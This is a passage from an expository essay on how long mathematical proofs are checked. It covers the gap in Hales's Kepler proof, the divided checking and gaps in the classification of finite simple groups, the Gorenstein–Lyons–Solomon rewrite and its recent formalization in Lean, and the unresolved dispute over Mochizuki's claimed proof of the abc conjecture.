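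The mathematician Doron Zeilberger (2010) argues in *Opinion 112* that the *Annals* took so long out of prejudice, because its editors didn't trust computers. He notes that the journal accepted a conventional proof by Daniel Biss in only a couple of months, and that this proof turned out to be seriously flawed. The Biss case is good evidence that a proof without computers can get too little scrutiny, but it doesn't show that the editors were hostile to Hales. They had invited him to submit the paper and found twelve referees for it.

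Hales says that the referees "became exhausted and quit". Lagarias, who edited the special issue with Fejes Tóth, describes the review as a single process lasting from 1998 to 2006. The authors revised the papers extensively in that time. A survey of the general method that Lagarias published during the review influenced the final form of the proof. In their foreword, he and Fejes Tóth call the reviewing "a particularly enormous and daunting task" and say that the proof's structure makes it hard for people to check every step reliably. On this account, the review served much of the usual purpose of refereeing even though the panel failed to certify the proof.

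### The gap in the main estimate

The published proof contained a gap. It was found during work on a blueprint, Hales's much more detailed version of the proof, written as a basis for formalization.

The gap concerned the main estimate, one of the central inequalities of the proof. The lines of a plane graph divide the surface of the sphere into regions, and the proof covered only regions bounded by a simple polygon, meaning a single closed loop that never touches itself. Some regions have other boundaries. If two loops meet at one point, for instance, the boundary of the region outside them passes through that point twice. The argument that such regions could be left out was incomplete.

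In 2009 Hales and colleagues supplied the missing argument, about a dozen pages long, and listed other corrections, most of them minor. The gap did not invalidate the theorem. The referees may not have seen the same passage, since the authors revised the papers so much between 1998 and 2006. Still, the gap was in the ordinary mathematical text, which the *Annals* regarded as successfully checked, and it went unnoticed through eight years of review. The Java program that the referees had barely looked at turned out to be fine. When Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow formally verified the list of tame graphs, they found nothing missing, although nearly half of the 5,128 entries were superfluous.

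## Divided checking: the classification of finite simple groups

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups was spread across about 500 articles, whereas the *Annals* panel of twelve referees had a single submission to check. Journals refereed the articles one by one, but nobody was responsible for checking that together they formed a complete proof. For about twenty years after the classification was announced, one major case had no published proof.

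### Groups and the theorem

A group is a collection of transformations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single transformation in the collection, and each transformation has an inverse, also in the collection, that undoes it. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the example of a cube, which has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, because any of its six faces can end up on top in any of four orientations.

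This group of 24 rotations breaks down into smaller groups. Each rotation rearranges the three axes that join the centres of opposite faces, and all six rearrangements occur. Four rotations leave every axis in place: doing nothing, and a half-turn about each axis. So the group splits into a group of 4 and a group of 6. These split again into three groups with 2 elements and one with 3, which can't be split further.

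A group that does not split like this is simple. (In technical terms, its only normal subgroups are itself and the one containing only the identity.) The 60 rotations of a regular dodecahedron form the smallest simple group that isn't cyclic.

Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, and always into the same ones, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. Unlike a set of primes, though, the same simple groups can combine to form many different groups. Solomon (2018) notes in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* that there are billions of groups with 1,024 elements, all built from ten copies of the group with two elements.

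The classification theorem says that every finite simple group is one of the following:

- a cyclic group with a prime number of elements, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon;
- an alternating group, which consists of the rearrangements of n objects that take an even number of swaps, for n at least 5 (the dodecahedron's group is the case n = 5);
- a member of one of sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type, most of which are built from matrices over finite number systems;
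- one of 26 sporadic groups, which fit into no family. The smallest has 7,920 elements and the largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53.

Finding these groups was hard enough, but most of the proof is about showing that there are no others.

### How the work was divided

The original, or first-generation, proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians, nearly all written between 1950 and the early 1980s. At the rates journal editors gave for ordinary papers, one person would need two to thirty years of full-time work to referee it.

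The overall argument is by contradiction. Suppose that the list is incomplete, and let G be the smallest simple group missing from it. Any smaller simple group found inside G must be on the list. This gives mathematicians a lot of information about G's internal structure, which they use to show that G was on the list after all.

They can't do this for every possible G at once. Solomon describes the standard division as a box with four compartments. Most simple groups consist of matrices, so one can sort them by whether the matrices are small or large, and by whether the underlying number system has an odd or even number of elements. But G is unknown, so nobody can assume that it consists of matrices. The authors had to define "small", "large", "odd" and "even" in terms of G's subgroups, and make sure that every possible G fell into some compartment.

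Divided checking means that different people check different parts of a proof, each to the usual standard, and nobody is responsible for checking that the parts fit together. A referee for a paper on large odd groups can certify everything in it without knowing whether the paper on large even groups draws the boundary in the same place. A mismatch is a real risk, because Solomon lists six simple groups, three of them sporadic, that count as even under one modern definition but not under another.

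According to Solomon, some articles in the proof also relied on papers that were never published. Extra referees for the published articles would not have helped, because those articles did not contain the missing arguments.

Daniel Gorenstein, who proposed a plan for the proof in 1972, came closest to checking the whole of it. *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker's history of the project, describes how he assigned tasks, tracked progress and became the authority whom everyone trusted. But he was running the project, and a colleague remembered him as its "chief optimist", whereas journals usually choose referees who are independent of the work.

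For a while, informal reading made up for some of this. Solomon (1995) recalls in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* that individuals and seminars tried seriously to understand most of the papers that appeared between 1960 and 1975. Then at least 3,000 pages of dense preprints arrived in five years, and the community couldn't keep up. Its mood had also changed. In 1972 no leading group theorist except Gorenstein expected the classification to be finished that century, but by 1976 almost everyone thought the problem was essentially solved.

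### The quasithin case

Gorenstein told the International Congress of Mathematicians that the theorem was "almost proved" (Gorenstein (1978), *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*). He estimated that 80% of the pages existed in print or as preprints. Aschbacher, in *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, dates completion to the summer of 1980 but notes that at least another thousand pages had yet to appear in print. Other accounts, including Lipton's *A Dumb Group Theory Question* (2018), date the announcement to 1983.

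Some of the missing pages concerned quasithin groups, which belong in the "small even" compartment. Size here is measured by a number called e(G). For a typical group of matrices over an even-sized number system, e(G) grows with the size of the matrices. Quasithin groups are those with e(G) at most 2. Small cases like this can be harder than large ones, because some of the most powerful general methods only work when a group is large enough in this sense.

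Geoffrey Mason had taken on the quasithin problem by 1976 and wrote an 800-page typescript about it. David Goldschmidt had found a different approach that Mason thought was better, and other people were using it to write what Solomon calls "beautiful papers". Mason assumed that somebody would soon prove the quasithin theorem the new way, so he put his nearly complete typescript aside and never finished it.

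The decision was reasonable for Mason, but it left the classification without a proof of one of its main cases. Nobody noticed until 1989 that the typescript also left some subcases untreated. Davies (2004), in *Whither Mathematics?*, says that attempts to combine the separate pieces into one account exposed many gaps, of which this was the most serious. Michael Aschbacher circulated a typescript on the missing subcases in 1992. Three years later it still needed editing, and neither he nor Mason had submitted the proof for publication.

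In 1995, Solomon still described the untreated subcases as "small". Aschbacher and Stephen Smith spent seven years on the problem. Their two volumes came out in 2004, and Solomon's *Book Review* (2005) lists them at 1,221 pages. That is one and a half times the length of the Mason manuscript that people had been relying on. The comparison is a little unfair, since the books classify all the quasithin groups and not just the ones that Mason missed.

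No referee had been asked to read Mason's typescript. Specialists mistakenly treated the unfinished manuscript as part of a finished proof, and defended this when outsiders asked about it. In *finite simple groups*, a message to a mailing list, Chow (2008) quotes an interview with the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre, who recalled that specialists would tell him the quasithin case was not a gap, "just something which has not been written". Serre thought this was the same as a gap. Chow had similar conversations, and writes that group theorists were still insisting into the 1990s that there was no gap.

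Serre was right. The manuscript was incomplete, and even if it had been complete, the specialists' answer would have been weak because nobody had refereed the manuscript.

The new proof had at least one motivated reader, Zvonimir Janko, who had discovered four of the sporadic groups. He suspected that there might be another among the quasithin groups and told John Thompson, one of the leading contributors to the classification, where to look. After the books came out, Janko wrote that he had read "ALL CRITICAL PLACES" and was now confident in the classification. Someone who suspects a counterexample is a good person to check a proof, although even Janko doesn't seem to have read every page.

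### The case that Harada and Solomon closed

Aschbacher wrote in 2004 that, to his knowledge, the quasithin theorem closed the last gap in the original proof. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon closed another gap, which *FORMATHEORIA* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as an omitted case involving a "standard component of type M̂22".

In much of the proof, the authors choose an element of G, often one that undoes itself when repeated, and study everything in G that commutes with it. They show that this part of G contains a large piece K, closely related to a simple group on the list. Then, for each of the many possible K, they find all the groups G in which it could occur in this way. Nobody had dealt properly with the case of M̂22, an enlarged version of one of the sporadic groups that Émile Mathieu found in the nineteenth century.

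The repair was much smaller than the quasithin one, and the list of simple groups stayed the same. But the omission shows the weakness of divided checking more clearly. Even if each paper on some other K was correct, someone could spot the missing case only by comparing the whole set of papers with the whole list of possible K.

### Was the theorem secure anyway?

Group theorists had never claimed that the proof was free of errors. Aschbacher (2005), in *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs*, says that no one can write out a very long and complicated argument without error. Slides from the University of Edinburgh (2005) attribute to him the statement that "the probability of error is one."

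Rough arithmetic shows why he could say this and still believe the theorem. If each of 500 articles has a 99% chance of containing no gap, the chance that all 500 are free of gaps is less than 1%. But if only one gap in a hundred is fatal, the chance that the proof has no fatal gap is about 95%. (The 99% and the one in a hundred are invented, and the calculation ignores gaps between articles.) So the number of gaps matters much less than whether people can repair them.

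The theorem turned out to be true. Axiom, an AI company, formalized the classification in Lean in October 2026, after resolving 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. Before then, the arguments for trusting the theorem were uneven in quality.

**Mathematicians had repaired every known gap.** Davies reports Aschbacher's observation that each one had needed only a moderate amount of extra work and had left the main lines of the proof intact. "Moderate" is a stretch for a repair of 1,221 pages. Davies answers that replacing every faulty link found so far doesn't guarantee that the rest of a chain is sound. He is right that a fatal gap could remain, but a long run of repairable gaps suggests that fatal ones are uncommon, just as a clean sample of the Kepler inequalities suggests that errors among them are uncommon.

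Smith argued that even if a whole new family of simple groups were discovered, the proof would probably have missed it because of one local mistake. Mathematicians could then add the family to the classification and carry on with the proof. Baldwin (2008) forwarded Smith's message to the same mailing list in *finite simple groups*.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the argument by contradiction relies on the list throughout. A newly discovered group would add a case wherever an author goes through all the possibilities for K, and it might lead to larger new groups. If the new group resembled the known ones, the existing methods would probably still work. According to Davies, Aschbacher accepted that a very different group would reopen the whole problem. Smith also acknowledged that he "and all the other experts" could be wrong.

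A flaw in one argument may not matter if other arguments lead to the same conclusion, but much of the classification did not yet have these alternatives. Davies adds that even a proof with many overlapping arguments can have a serious gap. By 1995 mathematicians had reworked some important parts, including most of the proof that every non-cyclic finite simple group has an even number of elements. But Solomon (2018) wrote in *Afterword to the article “A brief history of the classification”* that most of the proof would have two substantially different treatments only if three separate projects all succeeded. Until the quasithin case was settled, that part had no complete proof at all.

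**People had used the theorem constantly without finding a contradiction, but most uses would not reveal a missing group.** Aschbacher wrote in a 2004 article, extracted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, that virtually none of the major pre-1980 problems in finite group theory remained open, and that the subject had helped to solve problems in many other branches of mathematics.

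The proof that two elements are enough to generate any finite simple group relies on the classification. If the list lacked a group that needed three elements, the theorem would be false, but checking the groups on the list would not reveal the error. A better test is to prove a consequence of the classification without using it. Solomon gives an example from the theory of fusion systems, which are abstract structures related to groups. Andrew Chermak used the classification to prove a major result, and George Glauberman and Justin Lynd later showed how to prove it without the classification. If the result had turned out to be false, the classification would have been in doubt. A handful of tests like this is decent evidence that the list is complete, though they would not detect a missing group that satisfied every result tested.

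Together, these four arguments made it quite likely that the list was complete, but most of them are weaker evidence that the written proof was correct. Serre's complaint was about the written proof, so in 1990 one could accept all four arguments and still say that nobody had proved the theorem.

### What "proved" meant between 1983 and 2004

In 2001, Solomon predicted that the quasithin theorem would probably be published that year or the next. The number theorist Serge Lang called to tell him that you can never say a theorem will be proved until it is proved. By that standard, the classification remained a conjecture until at least 2004, though one with an enormous amount of supporting work.

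Group theorists used a looser standard. In the article that MacTutor excerpts, Aschbacher says that the finite simple groups "were deemed to have been classified" in about 1980. In practice, this meant that the experts believed known methods could handle every remaining part and that someone was working on each one. Their judgement of what people would be able to do was good, though optimistic by about twenty years. But it did not certify the proof, and outsiders could not tell from it which parts existed only as typescripts.

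This mattered to anyone who cited the theorem. A 1990 paper that relied on the full classification had proved its result only on the condition that the quasithin case could be proved. That condition was met in 2004 (or in 2008, if one includes M̂22), and the paper needed no changes. Authors could have stated the condition, as number theorists do when they assume the Riemann hypothesis, but they had little reason to because the classification had been announced as finished.

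Even after the quasithin volumes, those closest to the proof described it cautiously. The online magazine Plus quotes Aschbacher's statement that "(for the moment) the classification theorem can be regarded as a theorem". In the abstract of a talk, Texas State University's *Highlights from the Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (2023), Solomon describes the proof completed in 2004 as "a first draft".

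### When the experts retire

Davies warned in 2004 that most of the leading figures might stop working within ten years. The blog post *Last Person Standing* (2009) names Inna Capdeboscq as apparently the youngest of the few people who understood the proof well enough to repair it. It reports an estimate that in twenty years she would be the only one who hadn't retired.

Solomon thought that some of this talk was exaggerated. When Plus published a statement that nobody completely understood the whole proof, he replied in a comment that Thompson, Aschbacher and Richard Lyons understood it at least as well as Gorenstein had, and that he, Smith and probably several others came close. This is a fair correction, but the worry remains because these experts are aging. Gorenstein died in 1992, Aschbacher was born in 1944 and Solomon in 1948.

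The case for trusting the proof depends heavily on experts being able to repair gaps, so it weakens as those experts retire. Aschbacher and Smith were already experts, and they still needed seven years for the quasithin case. Someone who found a similar gap decades later would first have to learn the methods from thousands of pages of old papers, and might not be able to tell whether the gap was fatal or just a step that experts in 1978 knew how to fill.

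Aschbacher says that the original proof used "well-known" results whose proofs were scattered through the literature or did not appear in it at all. Experts could supply these proofs from memory, so the gaps mattered less while those experts were available. Gorenstein and Lyons had already decided by 1981 that somebody should write out the whole proof in one place.

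## Rewriting a proof so that it can be checked: Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon

Daniel Gorenstein and Richard Lyons decided to rewrite the whole classification of finite simple groups as one series of books that a reader could follow from start to finish. They recruited Ronald Solomon in the spring of 1982. Ten volumes of this second-generation proof have appeared, totaling 4,061 pages, and the proof is still unfinished.

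### One connected text

Solomon recalls that the aim was a complete proof that assumed only a short, clearly specified list of background results. With such a list, readers know exactly which "well-known" facts they are taking on trust.

The first volume of *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Number 1 (1994), lists the background results and lays out the proof in two grids, which give the main cases and the milestones in each case. A reader looking for a missing case, like the one Harada and Solomon settled in 2008, can now compare the chapters with a single plan.

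Number 2 (1996) collects general theorems about finite groups, and Number 3 (1998) collects facts about the known simple groups. The proof starts in Number 4 (1999), after 802 pages of preparation. Each volume from Number 4 on ends with a chapter on the properties of known groups used in that volume, so a specialist can check those properties without following the argument about the unknown group G.

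The background results include the signalizer functor theorems, on which both generations of the proof depend. These theorems give conditions under which compatible subgroups, found by studying different elements of G separately, all lie in one larger subgroup. *A new proof of the Nonsolvable Signalizer Functor Theorem* (2016) gives a very different proof of one of these theorems, so other people are strengthening the background results while the series continues.

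The list has also grown. The authors added results by other mathematicians that they use to identify many of the matrix groups. They also decided to quote Aschbacher and Smith's work on quasithin groups instead of redoing it, so anyone who wants the whole argument has to read another two long volumes.

### How the strategy differs

WMI Magazine's *Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (2023), from the University of Warwick, describes the new strategy as considerably different from the original. A reviewer of Number 1 wrote that the new proof was "mostly based on the methods developed for the first proof". Both descriptions are fair, because most of the tools are old, but Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon divide the cases differently and handle more of them together.

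One change moves the boundary between even and odd groups. Originally, a group G counted as even only if all its 2-local subgroups had a certain structure. A 2-local subgroup consists of all the elements of G that preserve some smaller subgroup with 2, 4, 8 or another power of 2 elements. A single exception, however small, made G odd, so people working on odd groups also had to deal with groups that were even in nearly every respect. The new series avoids this by using a broader definition, "even type".

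The drawback is that many older theorems about even groups cover only the narrower definition. Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon can't quote them until somebody extends the arguments.

The other change is to treat most large groups, odd and even, by the same method. Solomon illustrates it with 6 × 6 matrices. Suppose that the number system contains a number ω, other than 1, whose cube is 1, and let x be the matrix with 1, 1, ω, ω, ω², ω² down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A matrix that commutes with x can't mix the three pairs of coordinates, so it must have the form

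```
A 0 0
0 B 0
0 0 C
```

where A, B and C are 2 × 2 blocks. Each block ranges over a smaller version of the original group. If G is unknown but contains an element that behaves like x, the authors can use such smaller pieces, which are already on the list, to work out what G is.

When the number system has an odd number of elements, the proof uses an element of order 2, such as the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1. When the system has an even number of elements, −1 equals 1 and this matrix is the identity, so the proof uses an element whose order is an odd prime, such as x. Numbers 5 (2002), 7 (2018) and 8 (2018) treat this "generic case" in 1,299 pages.

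Number 6 (2005) covers the small odd groups. Together with Number 4 and these volumes, it proves that the smallest simple group missing from the list, if there were one, would have to be even.

Number 9 (2021) and Number 10 (2023) deal with even groups for which the method does not work. These groups resemble matrix groups over number systems based on both 2 and 3, so neither prime can be used to split them into useful pieces. Eleven of the 26 sporadic groups, including the Monster, are of this "bicharacteristic" type.

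### Ten volumes in 41 years

The years and page counts below come from the American Mathematical Society's bookstore. Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon's web page for the series dates Numbers 2, 3 and 6 one year earlier.

| Volume | Year | Pages | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number 1 | 1994 | 165 | Plan and background results |
| Number 2 | 1996 | 218 | General group theory |
| Number 3 | 1998 | 419 | The known simple groups |
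| Number 4 | 1999 | 341 | Uniqueness theorems |
| Number 5 | 2002 | 467 | Generic case, begun |
| Number 6 | 2005 | 529 | Small odd groups |
| *No volumes for 13 years* | | | |
| Number 7 | 2018 | 344 | Generic case, continued |
| Number 8 | 2018 | 488 | Generic case, completed |
| Number 9 | 2021 | 520 | Bicharacteristic groups, begun |
| Number 10 | 2023 | 570 | Bicharacteristic groups, completed |

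No eleventh volume seems to have appeared by late 2026, and the latest published plan is for twelve.

From 1982 to 2023, the authors produced about 99 pages a year and one volume every four years. The pace was steadier than the publication dates suggest, at 93 pages a year up to 2005 and 107 a year from then until 2023, even with the long break. For comparison, Aschbacher and Smith averaged about 174 pages a year over their seven years on the quasithin case.

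These figures measure how fast a few people can rebuild, simplify and write up a proof alongside their other work, and are very weak evidence of how fast anyone can read one. At the rates journal editors gave for ordinary papers, one person would need between six months and eight years of full-time work to referee all ten volumes.

The drop from 15,000 pages to about 5,000 also exaggerates how much simpler the proof has become, because the 5,000 exclude the quasithin volumes and the background results. "One of our big contributions is smaller fonts!" Solomon joked in an interview for *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas 2015).

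### Forecasts

When Thomas interviewed Solomon in 2015, the rewritten proof was expected to fill ten volumes and 6,000 to 7,000 pages. In 2018, Solomon expected twelve volumes and hoped to complete them by 2023, the sixtieth anniversary of the proof that every non-cyclic finite simple group has an even number of elements. In January 2023, WMI Magazine still gave the expected total as twelve volumes, but with only about 5,000 pages.

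To meet the 2018 forecast, the authors had to produce five more volumes in about five years, and they produced three. Their short-range forecast was much more accurate. Solomon said that they would submit Number 8 by August 2018, and it came out that year.

If the total is 5,000 pages, about 940 were left after Number 10. At the long-run pace of 99 pages a year, they would take until about 2032. The series may also need more than twelve volumes. Solomon had expected the bicharacteristic groups to be the main content of Number 9, but they ran over into Number 10, which he had tentatively reserved for something else.

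### Causes of delay

Gorenstein died in August 1992, before the first volume came out. Solomon calls this tragic, but says the project had made considerable progress in its first decade. His only comment on the gap between 2005 and 2018 is that "a hiatus ensued", so blaming the gap on any one cause would be a guess.

The project has always had few authors. Richard Foote and Gernot Stroth agreed early on to write some parts, but for most of the series Lyons and Solomon were the only surviving main authors. Inna Capdeboscq made small contributions to Numbers 6 and 7 and became a coauthor with Number 9. Lyons gave up his professorship at Rutgers in 2017, and Solomon was already an emeritus professor in 2018, so the later volumes have depended heavily on two people at an age when many mathematicians have stopped working.

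Some of the mathematics was also harder than the original plan allowed for. The quasithin problem concerns groups for which e(G), a measure of size, is at most 2. Number 1 assumed that whoever solved it would solve a slightly wider version that included some groups with e(G) = 3. Aschbacher and Smith kept to the original problem, which was already hard, and the extra groups went back to Lyons and Solomon. In 2018 Solomon thought that finishing by 2023 depended most on the e(G) = 3 case. Capdeboscq and Chris Parker had written a manuscript that overcame one of the difficulties.

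Solomon describes a statement about finite groups that would be very helpful in this case and is known to be true because it follows from the classification. "However, we are not permitted to quote the Classification Theorem," he writes. Doing so would make the argument circular, so he and his coauthors need another proof of the statement.

The last big piece is the uniqueness case for odd primes p. Here, nearly everything one can learn about G from its elements of order p lies inside a single smaller subgroup, so it is hard to identify G from them. Aschbacher handled this case in the first-generation proof. In *The uniqueness case*, Stroth uses a different technique, the amalgam method. By 2018 Stroth's manuscript ran to 600 pages, and Foote, Gorenstein and Lyons had written substantial drafts for a companion volume.

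This is uncomfortably similar to the case of Mason's quasithin typescript, because a large proof again depends on long unpublished manuscripts, one of them partly by somebody who died more than thirty years ago. But this time the authors acknowledge the dependence. The description of Number 9 states that the results for generic even groups still depend on "uniqueness theorems to appear later". Solomon's 2018 report lists the remaining work case by case, so a reader can tell what the new series has proved.

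### Why rebuilding catches errors

A referee can move past a step that seems plausible, but someone rewriting the proof has to write that step out and will probably notice if an argument is missing. The rewriter also has to make the definitions agree across chapters, so rewriting is a better way to find mismatches between parts than refereeing each article separately. The best evidence for this is the quasithin gap, which people found when they tried to combine the separate pieces into one account.

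The rewritten proof is still informal, so it may contain new mistakes, and other people have to read the books to find them. Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues maintain *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, and the 2022 version acknowledges eighteen people for finding errors, including Parker, Stroth and John Thompson. This is good evidence that experts read at least parts of the series closely, but it doesn't show whether anyone besides the authors has checked every page.

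Rewriting is also not a fully independent check, because Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon all worked on the first proof and could easily repeat its oversights. A rival project led by Ulrich Meierfrankenfeld, Bernd Stellmacher and Stroth offers a better cross-check on the even groups. It starts from the elements whose order is the prime on which the number system is based, which the Gorenstein–Lyons–Solomon method avoids. Solomon describes the two approaches as almost completely different and calls having both a "belt-and-suspenders" policy, justified by how many other theorems depend on the classification.

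Formalization gives much stronger assurance about individual steps, but it doesn't make a proof readable, and Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon wanted a readable proof.

### What the series is for now

In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues present a formal proof of 43.1 million lines that follows the first-generation proof. In 2023, WMI Magazine argued that finishing the second proof was "essential" because nobody could realistically check the original, so doubts might linger. That was a good argument then, but the formal proof has greatly weakened it. The last volumes of the second proof will add little to anyone's confidence that the list of simple groups is complete.

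Lyons and Solomon don't seem to have said publicly what the formalization means for their project, but Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that both worked with Axiom to repair the most serious flaw that its agents found in the published proof. Nie and colleagues, who are working on a separate formalization, cite the first two volumes of the series and thank both men for discussions.

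In 2015 Solomon told Thomas that one major aim of the rewriting was to have the proof "roughly in one location and accessible to people". That aim still stands, because a machine-checked proof doesn't meet it, especially one that follows the scattered original. Someone who wants to know why eleven sporadic groups appear together will learn more from Numbers 9 and 10, which give the first unified treatment of the bicharacteristic groups, than from such a proof.

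Reviewing Number 7, Stroth praises the authors for taking readers "by the hand" and says that even people who skip the details will see why the argument works. Stroth contributes to the project and so is not a neutral judge, but reviewers of the earlier volumes praised the writing just as highly.

Mathematicians also need to understand the proof so that they can reuse its methods. The organizers of a 2025 workshop, including Capdeboscq, wrote in Oberwolfach's *Finite Groups, Fusion Systems and Applications* (2025) that some of the programmes to revise the classification had led into new areas, such as fusion systems. With so many of the experts retiring, the need to understand the proof is a good reason to finish the books soon.

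## Convergence: Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture

Checking converges when competent people agree on whether a proof is correct. The experts who checked the Kepler conjecture and the classification of finite simple groups had too much to read, but when someone found a gap, they eventually agreed that it was a gap. Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released his claimed proof of the abc conjecture in August 2012. As of December 2026, experts still disagree about it, mostly because of a single step.

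### The conjecture

Let a and b be positive whole numbers with no common factor, and let c be their sum. Let d be the product of all the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so d is 210, ten times c. For most sums, d is larger than c. One exception is 3 + 125 = 128. Since 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, d is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, less than a quarter of c.

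There are infinitely many exceptions. In 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ, for instance, the middle number is always divisible by 8, and d counts only one of those three 2s, which is enough to keep d below c. The conjecture is that nearly all exceptions are slight. As O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, states it, for every ε > 0 there are only finitely many triples with

> c > d^(1 + ε)

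Since 128 is about 30^1.43, the triple 3 + 125 = 128 meets this condition for ε = 0.4 but not for ε = 0.5.

In *Fukugen*, the number theorist Fesenko (2016) quotes a description of the conjecture as a "balance or tension between addition and multiplication". A proof would have many consequences, including most of Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where x, y and z have no common factor. Then d is at most xyz, which is less than z³. With ε = 1, the conjecture implies that zⁿ is at most κz⁶ for some fixed number κ. This is impossible once n is large enough, though finding how large requires knowing κ.

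### Taking numbers apart

Fesenko, who supports Mochizuki's theory, explains that it approaches the abc conjecture indirectly. Mochizuki aims to prove an inequality about elliptic curves, which are curves with equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and that inequality implies the abc conjecture.

His method comes from anabelian geometry, which recovers a number system from its symmetries. These number systems extend the rational numbers with solutions of some polynomial equations, such as √2. The symmetries form a group, which has only one operation, but mathematicians can use it to reconstruct both addition and multiplication. Mochizuki proved a conjecture of Alexander Grothendieck in this field in 1995, so number theorists had good reason to take his announcement seriously.

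Mochizuki calls the new theory inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT, and gives a simplified account of it in *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026). The account takes two copies of the whole numbers and matches each number in one with its Nth power in the other. If N is 2, then 2 goes with 4 and 3 goes with 9. Their product, 6, goes with 36, which is 4 × 9, but their sum, 5, goes with 25, whereas 4 + 9 is 13. So the two copies share their multiplication and their groups of symmetries, but not their addition. Mochizuki says he has an algorithm that starts from the shared data and describes the addition in both copies at once, with a limited amount of blurring.

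The blurring matters because it leads to a bound on the size of numbers. Call the logarithm of a number its height, so that taking the Nth power multiplies the height by N. If the algorithm shows that this multiplication changes the height h by no more than a small error E, then

> Nh ≤ h + E, and therefore h ≤ E / (N − 1)

With N = 10 and E = 18, h is at most 2. Mochizuki needs a bound like this on the heights of elliptic curves. The purpose of the theory is to show that, in this setting, multiplying something by ten hardly changes it, although that sounds absurd.

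### Nine years to publication

In November 2012, Cathy O'Neil objected to calling Mochizuki's work a proof. She said that an argument becomes a proof only when its author can readily convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's responsibility.

The four papers fill 719 printed pages. At the rates journal editors gave for ordinary papers, refereeing them would take one person 1 to 18 months of full-time work. But a reader has to learn a lot first. Mochizuki's plan for formalizing the theory includes seventeen earlier papers, published between 1995 and 2015.

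In 2015, Oxford University held a workshop where many number theorists who were new to the theory read and presented Mochizuki's earlier papers. Kiran Kedlaya of the University of California, San Diego, recalls in ZEN University's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that he found the workshop enlightening but that it produced no breakthrough in understanding.

In March 2018, Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Goethe University Frankfurt spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze won a Fields Medal later that year. Scholze and Stix concluded that there was no proof and titled their manuscript *Why abc is still a conjecture*. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. He says they have since refused numerous offers to continue the discussion.

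Mochizuki's institute published the papers in its journal in 2021. He was the journal's editor-in-chief, so other editors handled the submission without him. Later that year, Scholze repeated the main objection in a review for zbMATH Open, a database of mathematical publications.

In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, Mochizuki (2025) relies heavily on peer review. He points out that his theory now consists of five papers in two recognized journals, whereas Scholze and Stix never published their manuscript in one. For most papers, acceptance by a journal is decent evidence of correctness because nobody has given a specific reason for doubt. But Scholze and Stix had said which step they thought failed, and the referees' reports are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how the referees dealt with the objection. Keeping Mochizuki out of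 the decision removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but it couldn't show whether the disputed step is correct.

### From Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12

The disputed step is in the third paper. Theorem 3.11 describes the algorithm's output. Corollary 3.12 derives the inequality from that theorem by comparing two objects, the q-pilot and the Θ-pilot. In the simplified version with powers, the q-pilot is the original number, with height h, and the Θ-pilot is its Nth power, with height Nh.

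Because of the blurring, the algorithm returns a range of possibilities for the Θ-pilot, with heights down to Nh − E. If the q-pilot is one of these possibilities, then h is at least Nh − E, which is the inequality Mochizuki wants. With N = 10 and E = 18 again, a q-pilot of height 5 would have to belong to a range that starts at 32, so it can't exist. The argument works only if the q-pilot must be in the range and both heights are on the same scale.

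(This leaves out nearly all of the theory. In the papers, for example, several factors take the place of N. They are the squares j² for every j from 1 to (ℓ − 1)/2, where ℓ is a prime number.)

#### Why Scholze and Stix say nothing is left

Mochizuki works with many copies of the same data, labeled to keep them apart. Each copy, which he calls a Hodge theater, is a large package of data built from the elliptic curve. Heights in different Hodge theaters belong to different copies of the real number line. Scholze and Stix identify these copies with one another, on the grounds that they are isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure and differ only in their labels.

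Once there is a single number line, the link between the two sides matches something of height h with something of height Nh. If we take that literally, h = Nh, which is false unless h is zero. We can avoid the contradiction by recording that the link multiplies heights by N, but then the comparison reduces to h = h. Blurring doesn't help, because E must be at least (N − 1)h to guarantee that the range includes the q-pilot. The inequality then holds for every h, so it gives no bound on h.

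Mathematicians routinely replace objects with isomorphic copies, and they expect a sound argument to remain valid when they do. David Roberts made this point in a comment on Peter Woit's blog post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025). He compares Mochizuki's labels to two people worrying that they must put their names on their own copies of the complex numbers in case something goes wrong. James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length and came to share the objection, compares the labels to running the two sides of a faulty line of code on separate computers so that no error message appears.

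Mochizuki also has to bring the two sides together eventually, and he describes the final comparison of the q-pilot and the Θ-pilot as taking place "relative to a single ring structure", which means within one system of addition and multiplication. Scholze and Stix say the information disappears at that step. Scholze doesn't expect a repair, and wrote in 2020 that "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work."

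#### Why Mochizuki says the identification is illegitimate

Mochizuki replies that the link preserves multiplication but not addition, so it is not an isomorphism of number systems. Treating the two sides as the same system adds an assumption that he deliberately kept out of the theory. In his view, the contradiction shows that this assumption is wrong.

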